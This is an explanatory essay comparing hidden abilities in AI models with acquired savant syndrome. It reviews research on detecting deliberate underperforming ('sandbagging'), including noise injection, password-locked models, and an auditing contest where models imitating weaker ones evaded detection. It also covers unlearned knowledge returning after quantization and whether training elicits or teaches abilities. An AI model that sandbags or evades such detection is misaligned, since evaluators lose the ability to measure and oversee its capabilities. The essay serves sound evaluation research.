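Here *m* is the model's best score with noise, *g* is the score from guessing, and *s* is the model's score when it is not sandbagging. Suppose *s* is 75% and *g* is 25%. If noise raises the sandbagging score from 5% to 25%, the improvement ratio is 5, but the recovered share of hidden knowledge is zero. If noise raises it from 20% to 60%, the ratio is only 3, but the recovered share is 70%.

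Tice and colleagues give too few absolute scores to calculate this share for most of their models, but other parts of their study rule out guessing. The answers to GSM8K problems are numbers, which a model can hardly ever guess correctly, and noise improved all four underperforming models on that test. In another experiment, they told Llama 3 8B to get at most a certain percentage of the science questions right and varied the percentage. The model roughly complied, up to its normal limit of about 75%. Noise improved its score at every setting below 70%, including settings well above 25%, where a switch to guessing would have lowered the score, so noise restored some real ability, at least in this model.

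The signal was weakest on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems where guessing cannot help. With only one sweep through the noise levels, underperforming models beat the best result from their ordinary versions 58% of the time on GSM8K, compared with 96% on the science questions. Guessing may have partly inflated the science ratios. Mathematics problems also take several steps, and noise can spoil any of them.

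The ratio has another bias, because it uses the best of about 500 scores. Imagine a model that guesses on 100 four-choice questions. It averages 25 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 4.3. If it guessed afresh 500 times, its best score would be around 38, which gives a ratio of 1.5 without any hidden ability. A model that averages 75 has the same standard deviation, so luck would also add about 13 points to its best score, but its ratio would be only 1.18. Luck therefore inflates the ratio much more for a model with a low original score, which is exactly the kind of model the method is supposed to detect. (Real noised models tend to repeat many of their answers from one run to the next, so the actual bias is probably smaller.)

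Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the best noise level on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. They could also compare each sandbagging model with a truly weak model that gets the same score without noise. If noise improves both equally, the improvement is not a sign of hidden ability.

### Later tests of noise

The hardest test so far used models built to avoid detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, some password-locked and others harmless but with odd behaviour. A second team had to identify the sandbagging ones. It classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train them.

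Neither attempt used noise, but the researchers tried it afterwards on the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, both versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights. The average improvement ratio was 1.094 (standard deviation 0.116) on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 (standard deviation 0.076) on tasks where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but of little practical use. If the ratios follow bell curves with these averages and spreads, a randomly chosen sandbagging task would have a higher ratio than a randomly chosen normal one only about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

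Noise raised Cedar's score by as much as a quarter on two difficult reasoning tests. But it often raised the score almost as much when Cedar had the password and so should not have been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues concluded that adding noise can sometimes reveal tasks on which a model could do better, but that the method is unreliable and cannot distinguish sandbagging from unintentional underperformance. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration, by contrast, fully restored the performance of both models.

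They also found that noise typically doubled the scores of models that had only been prompted to sandbag. Such a model keeps its usual weights and scores badly because it is following an unusual instruction, and noise may easily disrupt that. Cedar, by contrast, had learned to imitate the answer probabilities of a real, weaker model. Its mistakes and its correct answers both came from its weights, so there is no obvious reason why noise should damage the mistakes first.

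A model that imitates a weaker model is also much harder to spot than one that scores 5%. So the method worked worst on the models that were hardest to spot, and its best results came from models that an evaluator could have caught in simpler ways.

Fabien Roger, one of Tice's co-authors, got similarly mixed results in *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*. He added noise to a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing a text, rather than to its weights. When he told a model to answer arithmetic questions like a toddler who can't count well, noise clearly helped if the model had to answer at once, but only moderately if it could reason step by step.

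Roger then tried a password-locked mathematics model on 32 harder problems. Noise didn't help when the model always chose its most likely next word. When it chose with some randomness, the best of 100 noise patterns gave a small improvement, which luck could easily explain. A commenter on the post puts the locked model's usual score at 3%, or about one problem in 32. At that rate, even if the noise did nothing, the best of 100 runs would usually solve at least four problems, assuming the model tried each problem once per run.

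The same commenter reports raising the locked model's score from 3% to 23% by applying a change to its activations that a search algorithm had found. If so, a small change was enough to bring out the ability, and random changes tended to miss it. So failing to find an ability by adding noise is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Noise injection is also often impractical for outside evaluators of commercial models because it requires access to the weights, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) points out. Some models told to underperform seem to favour particular answer positions, the bias that gives the paper its title. A model that chose its answers purely by position would score near chance without using its knowledge, so a low score does not always mean that the model worked out the right answer and avoided it.

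All the models Tice's team tested date from 2024 or earlier, and most had 14 billion weights or fewer. Taylor's team used a larger model, also from 2024. Neither study shows how the much stronger models of 2026 would respond.

### Removing components from ordinary models

*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) gave an early sign that damage could improve an ordinary model. It reported that removing part of a language model's weights after training could often improve its performance, without any additional data.

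A layer's weights form a table of numbers, or matrix. Mathematicians can split any matrix into a sum of simpler ones, ordered from the largest contribution to the smallest:

W = W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + …

Sharma and colleagues kept the few largest components of a matrix and discarded the rest. For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and 4,000 columns has up to 1,000 components, and keeping 5% of them would leave the 50 largest. Removing the smaller components from some of the later layers made the model better at reasoning tests.

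*Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) offers an explanation. In many of the cases where the trimming helped, the full model had predicted a generic word and the trimmed model gave the right answer. Suppose that in a story, Maria flew to Lima, and the model has to continue "Maria is now in". The word "the" often follows "in", so the model has a strong habit of favouring it. To use invented numbers, this habit might give "the" a score of 5, while the story gives "Lima" a score of 4. If the discarded components contributed 3 points to "the" and nothing to "Lima", trimming lowers "the" to 2 and leaves "Lima" at 4, so the model answers correctly.

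This is the closest parallel in AI to Snyder's account, in which a familiar concept hides the details that a person has seen. But Sharma and colleagues tried different ways of trimming each model for each test and kept those that scored best, whereas a brain injury involves no such search.

### Specialists near the original weights

Noise can also improve models that nobody has told or trained to fail, contrary to what Tice and colleagues assumed. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found many improved versions of ordinary language models simply by changing their weights at random. Their procedure has four steps:

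1. Make up to 5,000 copies of a model and add different random noise to each.
2. Score every copy on 200 practice questions.
3. Keep the best 50 copies.
4. Have all 50 answer each question in a separate test, and take the most common answer.

The test questions are new, so copies that scored well in step 2 only by luck cannot inflate the final score, a protection that Tice's improvement ratio lacked.

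On GSM8K, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights reached 86.7% with this method. Gan and Isola broke down the change from the original model. Of the 86.7 points, 19.0 came from problems that the original had solved but written in the wrong format, such as by leaving out the marker that should precede the final answer. Another 12.3 came from problems that it had got wrong. The new method also lost 0.7 points on problems that the original had answered correctly. The original must therefore have scored about 56%, and around three-fifths of the gains came from better formatting. (Elsewhere the paper gives the same model's original score as 79.8%, presumably with more lenient marking.)

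Anyone who looked only at the rise from 56% to 87% would greatly overestimate how much mathematical ability the noise revealed. Formatting failures still matter to safety evaluators, though, because they can make a test miss an ability.

Some of the 12.3 points also come from voting. Fifty versions voting together will often beat any single one, because their scattered mistakes cancel out. To test for this, Gan and Isola had the unchanged model answer repeatedly and vote, and the noised copies still did better on most tests. The best single copy also beat the original, but by much less than the group of 50 did.

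Larger models had more improved versions close to their original weights. None of 500 noised copies of the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights matched or beat the original on GSM8K, compared with 64% of copies of the model with 32 billion. The 64% is weaker evidence than it appears, because noise that changed a few answers without any overall effect would match or beat the original about half the time. The share of copies that improved by a fixed margin, such as five percentage points, also rose with model size, which is stronger evidence.

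Most of the improved copies were specialists. Across seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, a change that helped with one tended to make the model worse at others. If the original model had been sandbagging in general, the same change should have helped with all of them. Gan and Isola also improved OLMo 3, a model whose training data and methods are public, so they could check that nobody had trained it to underperform.

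A much simpler experiment suggests why random changes can work. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves of several kinds, such as straight lines, waves and sawtooth patterns. They then showed it the beginning of a straight line and made 1,000 random changes to its weights:

- In a network without any training, small changes hardly affected the output, and none gave a good continuation.
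- In the network trained on mixed curves, different changes produced different kinds of continuation, and some followed the line well.
- In a network trained only on straight lines, the original continuation was already nearly perfect, so there was nothing to gain.

The network trained on mixed curves had learned how to continue a line, but it could not tell from the beginning of the curve which of the patterns it had learned to use. Some of the random changes happened to favour the right one, but none could supply a pattern the network had never learned.

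Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, suggest why such simple changes can be enough. For each of 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, they trained one list of numbers per layer and added it to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates. Across 18 models, average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as with a standard fine-tuning method that adjusts far more numbers. Because the added numbers are the same for every question in a task, the model must use its existing abilities to distinguish one question from another. Gröger and colleagues argue that the random changes behind Gan and Isola's specialists also draw on abilities the model already has. But they trained the numbers they added, so their results do not show how often random ones would work.

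### Knowledge that returns after compression

Sometimes a disturbance brings back knowledge that developers have tried to remove, such as private data or instructions for making weapons. Retraining the model from scratch would be very expensive, but developers can instead use "unlearning", a short round of extra training that stops the model from producing the unwanted material.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reported that unlearned knowledge can come back when someone quantizes the model, which means rounding its weights to save memory. People routinely do this to run large models on cheaper computers, with no intention of recovering anything.

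*QUAIL* (2026) explains the effect with the arithmetic of rounding. Quantization to N bits divides the range of the weights into steps of equal width:

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N

Quantization then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of Δ. Suppose the weights range from −1 to 1, and unlearning has changed one of them from 0.300 to 0.305. With 4 bits, Δ is 2/16 = 0.125, and both values round to 0.25, which erases the change. With 8 bits, Δ is 2/256, or about 0.008. The old value rounds to 0.297 and the new one to 0.305, so the change remains.

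More generally, if a weight is equally likely to lie anywhere between two steps, rounding erases a change of size δ with probability 1 − δ/Δ, as long as δ is smaller than the step size Δ. For a change of 0.005, the probability is 96% with 4 bits and 36% with 8 bits. Unlearning methods usually make small changes, because large ones would damage the model's other abilities. Compressing the model after unlearning may therefore produce almost the same model as compressing it before.

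Rounding counts as a perturbation because it isn't aimed at recovering anything in particular. But its effect is far from random, since it gives most weights the values they would have had without the unlearning. Random noise moves a weight away from its old value as often as towards it, so the success of rounding gives no reason to expect noise to work equally well.

The recovery is also less mysterious than a new talent after a stroke, because the developers know that the model had the knowledge before the unlearning and can test the original model to find out how much it had. It is another case of a second intervention undoing the first, as in Sprague's cats.

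Developers can try to prevent the recovery by making larger changes during unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* found this approach promising, but it can make the model worse in general. *KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method whose effects largely survived compression to both 8 and 4 bits. The 4-bit version became somewhat less capable overall, but it showed no consistent return of the removed knowledge. A compression test alone cannot show whether the method destroyed the knowledge or just moved the weights too far for rounding to undo the change.

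## When an intervention brings out an ability, was the ability already there?

We can test whether an intervention released an ability or taught it by measuring how much information about the task the intervention supplied. If the ability requires more than that, the brain or model must already have held the rest.

### Counting bits

Information theorists measure information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, two bits settle a choice among four, and in general

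bits = log₂(number of equally likely options)

The answers to 1,000 four-choice questions amount to 2,000 bits, two per question. Tice's team added noise to a model about 500 times and kept the best score. The noise was random, so it contained no information about the answers. Only the choice of the best run depended on the answers, and choosing one run out of 500 supplies at most log₂(500), or about 9 bits.

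Choosing the best of 500 noised runs provides about nine bits of selection, which can raise a score a little through luck. Getting 700 out of 1,000 answers right by choosing among random answer sheets would take nearly 650 bits. So if the best of the 500 runs gets 700 right, the model can't have got the answers from the noise or the choice.

Gan and Isola tested the chosen copy on new questions, which removes even the help from luck. Gröger and colleagues ran a smaller version of the same search. For each of 18 models, they tried 300 random changes to the weights, kept the 20 copies that scored best on one set of school mathematics problems, and tested those copies on another set. In 12 of the models, some copies still beat the original, but on average only about a fifth of the 20 did, so most of them had done well on the first set by luck.

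Counting bits does not show how the noise helped. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and added a random bias to the scores a model uses to pick each next word. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as disturbing all the weights. They attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting, and see no need to assume that there are specialist models near the original weights. Even on their account, the correct answers have to come from the model, because a random bias contains no mathematical knowledge.

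A few bits of information can make a large difference to a system that already has the right options. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the question "What is 2 + 2?" Correct replies include "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2", and one example is enough to show which kind of reply the questioner wants. If a model has 64 equally likely ways to approach a task, six bits are enough to pick the right one, however much knowledge that approach requires.

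Their measure, excess description length (EDL), applies to training on examples with known answers:

EDL = Σ (surprise at each training answer − average surprise of the finished model at new answers)

The surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer just before training on it. In an invented example, the finished model's average surprise is 0.3 bits. If surprise over four examples is 2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 bits, the EDL is 1.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 2 bits. If it falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.3 over 100 examples, the EDL is about 85 bits. Donoway and colleagues would read the first result as a sign that training brought out an existing ability, which AI researchers call elicitation, and the second as a sign that it taught a new one.

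They report that teaching a model to multiply beforehand cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of 10 to 100. When they randomly shuffled the answers, leaving nothing to learn, the EDL fell to nearly zero. But a model can also get better at predicting answers just by learning their format, so researchers need to score the answers separately from the format.

Eliciting an ability and teaching it differ by degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures the shortest program that gets a model to perform well at a task. Models trained only on general text could often perform well, but some needed programs of megabytes or even gigabytes. After the models were trained further to make them useful, a program of less than a kilobyte could be enough. It would be odd to call an ability latent if bringing it out took a gigabyte-long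 program.

### How much does a head injury teach?

Neither a blow to the head nor 15 minutes of identical magnetic pulses gives the brain information about a skill such as playing the piano, so any skill a person shows immediately afterwards must come from what the brain already held. But people start learning as soon as they try something. Amato's first session at the keyboard lasted about five hours, and he could hear the result of every key he pressed. This reasoning is therefore most useful for abilities that researchers test before any practice. Snyder's dot experiment nearly meets this condition because it gave participants no feedback.

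Journalists and doctors also choose the most striking patients, much as Tice's team kept the best of 500 runs. Choosing one person from the 55.9 million who have a mild head injury each year provides up to 26 bits of information. If all of them guessed the weekdays of dates, about one would get nine in a row right, since 7⁹ is about 40 million. Luck could not explain how someone reliably names the weekday for hundreds of dates, as Serrell is supposed to do. Selection for prior experience is a bigger concern than selection for luck, because many of the 55.9 million will have had some training in music or art before the injury.

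### Having an ability and showing it

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is capable of, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt for testing a model's French could ask it to imitate a professional translator, but could not include a French–English dictionary, because the model could then look up the words.

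*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It defines a capability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the numbers a model calculates as it works) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training. This rule can give odd results. If a worked example in the prompt makes a model succeed, the ability was latent, but if the model succeeds only after training on the same example, the ability was absent, even though the example contains the same information either way. Counting bits avoids this problem, although researchers still have to decide how many bits are too many.

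### Unlocking a known ability

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether training can recover an ability they knew was there. They password-locked models of about 7 billion weights by training them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, training on a single correct solution often restored most of the hidden performance. One program cannot teach a model to solve hundreds of unrelated programming problems, so the training must have worked mainly by showing the model which of its two ways of answering to use. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Each answer supplies only two bits of information, so 300 supply 600, and Greenblatt and colleagues also suspect that a model can memorise short answers more easily than it can learn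 from them.

When the researchers trained the locked models on solutions by Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B. This result is even harder to explain as teaching, because the models could not have learned the extra ability from solutions that lacked it. They still did worse than they did with the password, so the poor examples brought out only part of what they could do.

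Training on demonstrations of one kind of problem also restored performance on others that nobody had demonstrated, sometimes including those the researchers had locked with a different password. Savant skills rarely spread like this, although Kunadia's patient reported an equally broad set of new abilities after his crash.

These models were easy to unlock partly because the researchers had hidden the ability with a short round of training, which another short round could reverse. In a smaller experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues locked models from the start of their training and got broadly similar results. They warn that the method may fail when nobody can provide good examples, as could happen if a model's hidden abilities exceed those of human experts.

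### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

Reinforcement learning can train a model without showing it solutions. For mathematics and programming, the model usually tries each problem several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Scores can rise a great deal, but Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this training mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally.

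They compared models by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A base model, one that has not yet had reinforcement learning, might have a 2% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt. Its chance of solving a given problem at least once in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87. If training then made it solve 40% of the problems every time and the rest never, its score would rise from 2% to 40% with one attempt per problem but fall from 87% to 40% with 100.

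Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. However, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that solutions from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing ones.

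Guessing could account for part of the base models' advantage. Yue and colleagues used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.64. Models do not guess like this, but they can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that the models rarely solved. They found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its base model at every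 number of attempts up to 1,024.

The hand checks covered only a few problems, so the stricter count seriously challenges the mathematics results. It challenges the programming results less, where base models also caught up, because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck. Even if the base model never caught up, that would not prove that the trained model had a new ability. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raised its success rate to one in ten, an existing ability would look like a new one.

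Training can also make a model lose solutions. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), these are mostly solutions to problems that the base model rarely solves. If the base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, eight training attempts will all fail 92% of the time, leaving no success to reinforce. Yet the base model would have had a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

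### One word and 250 hints

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to find which parts of a model's solutions accounted for the gain from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a small model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began its solutions with "Alright". When the researchers made the base model start with the same word and write the rest itself, it scored 13.2%, about a third of the way to the trained model's score.

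The model chooses from a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 words and word fragments, so specifying one takes about 17 bits. The answers to the 120 problems amount to about 1,200 bits, and "Alright" contains no mathematics. The base model must therefore already have been able to solve the extra problems at least some of the time. The word probably made the model more likely to work through a problem step by step, since without it the model often started calculating immediately.

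Zhang and colleagues also let the base model write a solution but replaced its next word with the trained model's wherever the two models ranked different words first. Replacing only about 4% of the words raised the score to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain.

The 4% figure understates the trained model's help. The solutions averaged about 6,200 words and word fragments, so the trained model supplied around 250 of them per solution. Even if each were a choice between only two options, together they could convey about 250 bits of information, while specifying an AIME answer takes about ten. The trained model could therefore have supplied much of the solution. The experiment shows where the two models differ, but not that the base model could have solved the problems by itself.

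### How much can a reward teach?

When language models are trained by reinforcement learning, the reward after each attempt usually shows only whether the attempt was right or wrong. The *TRL documentation* from the AI company Hugging Face estimates that this training extracts roughly one bit per attempt. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes the argument that such a sparse signal can only bring out behaviours the base model already has. But the information adds up over many attempts, and *sft v rl* (2025) reports an estimate by John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines that 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each could supply up to 320,000 bits.

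That would be enough to encode the answers to 160,000 four-choice questions, so the count does not rule out teaching here, though it does for noise. The true amount is smaller when success is rare, because another failure gives the model little information. At a success rate of 2%, each attempt supplies about 0.14 bits, and the total falls to about 45,000 bits. If every attempt fails, the rewards supply no information.

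The usual training formula has the same limit. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that it compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If one of eight attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ 2.6, and each failure has a small negative advantage. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (In practice, programmers add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing from such problems, although they may be the ones that most require a new ability.

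The count can also measure how much training changed a model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust only 13 numbers in a model with about 8 billion weights. The model then scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. That is too little space to hold a course in arithmetic, so the model must already have had nearly all the mathematics it needed. Some of the gain may also have come from better formatting, as it did in Gan and Isola's experiment.

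### When the parts are there but the whole is not

A model might have every skill a solution requires and still be unable to combine them. Qu (2026) tested this in *Primitives and Paths* with two operations on five-digit strings. The first moves the leading digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. The second adds three to the leading digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each test problem required two to four steps and used both operations.

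Qu gave three small models different lessons and then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded before and after it:

| Lessons before reinforcement learning | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 mixed examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
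| Both, plus 300 mixed examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After separate lessons, all three models could do each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning, while Gemma rose to 48%. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning.

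Gemma succeeded six times in 128,000 attempts, or about once in 21,000. At that rate, the test's 9,600 attempts would produce no successes about 64% of the time, so the test would probably have missed the ability. Gemma had not yet reliably learned to combine the operations, but it succeeded often enough for the rewards to build on. This is the third reading of "latent", readiness to learn.

Testing the parts separately can mislead too. In another condition, models learned the first operation and then trained on 300 mixed examples, but never on the second operation alone. They almost always failed when Qu tested the second operation alone, yet they sometimes used it correctly within a longer solution. An examiner would face the same problem with a person who could play a chord in a familiar song but not on request.

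If a model never solves a problem, it needs outside help. Cai and colleagues first looked for problems that a model could barely solve or could not solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model worked solutions to 20 such problems before more reinforcement learning. Across five models, the average score with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning alone.

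Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that the models gained new abilities. They may be right, but 60 worked solutions are few, and Greenblatt's locked models often needed only one to recover an ability they already had. Some of Cai's models may already have been able to solve the extra problems once in several thousand attempts, which a test with 256 attempts would usually miss. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on examples and reinforcement learning can each either bring out abilities or create them, so the name of the method does not show whether an ability is new.

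These experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, and Qu's had fewer than 2 billion. Large AI companies train much larger models for much longer, and their training may differ in how much it brings out existing abilities and how much it creates new ones.

### What can models show about patients?

Nobody appears to have published an argument that uses acquired savants to draw conclusions about AI models, or the reverse. The comparison here is therefore an inference from two separate sets of evidence, not an established position in either field.

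| | AI model | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Ability beforehand | Researchers can hide one they know is there | Mostly memories, sometimes old work |
| Comparison | An identical copy without the intervention | Other people, if anyone |
| Repetition | As often as researchers like, from the same starting point | One injury, and every test gives some practice |
| Practice afterwards | None unless someone trains the model | Often months, usually unrecorded |
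| Who else has the ability | Every copy of the model | Unknown |

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* adds that an algorithm can repeat a task without getting tired, and that people cannot set aside what they already know. A patient may try harder on a drawing test just because she knows she is supposed to have become an artist.

Some reasoning applies equally to brains and models, whether or not they work alike, because it concerns information and chance. An intervention that supplies no information about a task, such as noise in a model's weights or a magnetic pulse at the temple, cannot have taught that task. Poor performance on one test does not prove that an ability is missing. When researchers pick the most impressive result from many, they need to test it again on new material.

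Other conclusions from language models do not carry over to the brain. Language models can have latent mathematical skill because they were trained on a huge amount of text, including mathematics. They are therefore a better parallel for visual detail, which nearly everyone's brain holds, than for piano technique, which an untrained person's brain lacks.

Generalising is also easier across copies of a model than across people, whose brains and experiences differ. If noise reveals an ability in one copy, every other copy has it too, because the weights are identical.

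A similar effect is also poor evidence of a similar cause. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows that human bias can distort how researchers interpret such comparisons, and it distinguishes mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary. A model in which a strong habit hides the right answer shows that Snyder's kind of suppression is possible, but not that it happens in the left anterior temporal lobe. The savant cases are no better as evidence about machines. Evaluators should worry about hidden abilities in AI because researchers have found them in AI models, and those findings don't depend on whether the savant stories are true.

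### What does a failure to find an ability show?

If a model fails a task *n* times in a row, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or 0.3% after 1,000 failures. That rate hardly matters to someone who needs a reliable assistant, but at a 0.3% success rate, someone who can make another 1,000 attempts and check each result would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

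That calculation applies only to the prompt and method that produced the failures. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt might exist that nobody has found. What researchers can do is try their method on models with known hidden abilities and count how often it works. Suppose that an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is hiding an ability, and that the method never raises a false alarm. A negative result then changes the estimate as follows:

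| Share of known hidden abilities that the method finds | Chance of a hidden ability after a negative result |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

Nobody can make this calculation for savant skills, because no volunteer is known to have a hidden one. When magnetic stimulation fails to improve someone's drawing, the volunteer may have no hidden ability, or may have one that the pulses failed to release. The failed nine-dot replications are good evidence that the current does not help much with that puzzle, but much weaker evidence about whether people have a hidden ability to solve it.

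Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by first confirming that volunteers have the relevant information. They could show them unfamiliar shapes and check that they can tell each one from a slightly altered copy. The volunteers would then draw the shapes from memory, with real stimulation on one day and a convincing sham on another. If the real stimulation made no difference to the drawings, it would have failed to bring out visual detail that the volunteers were known to have.
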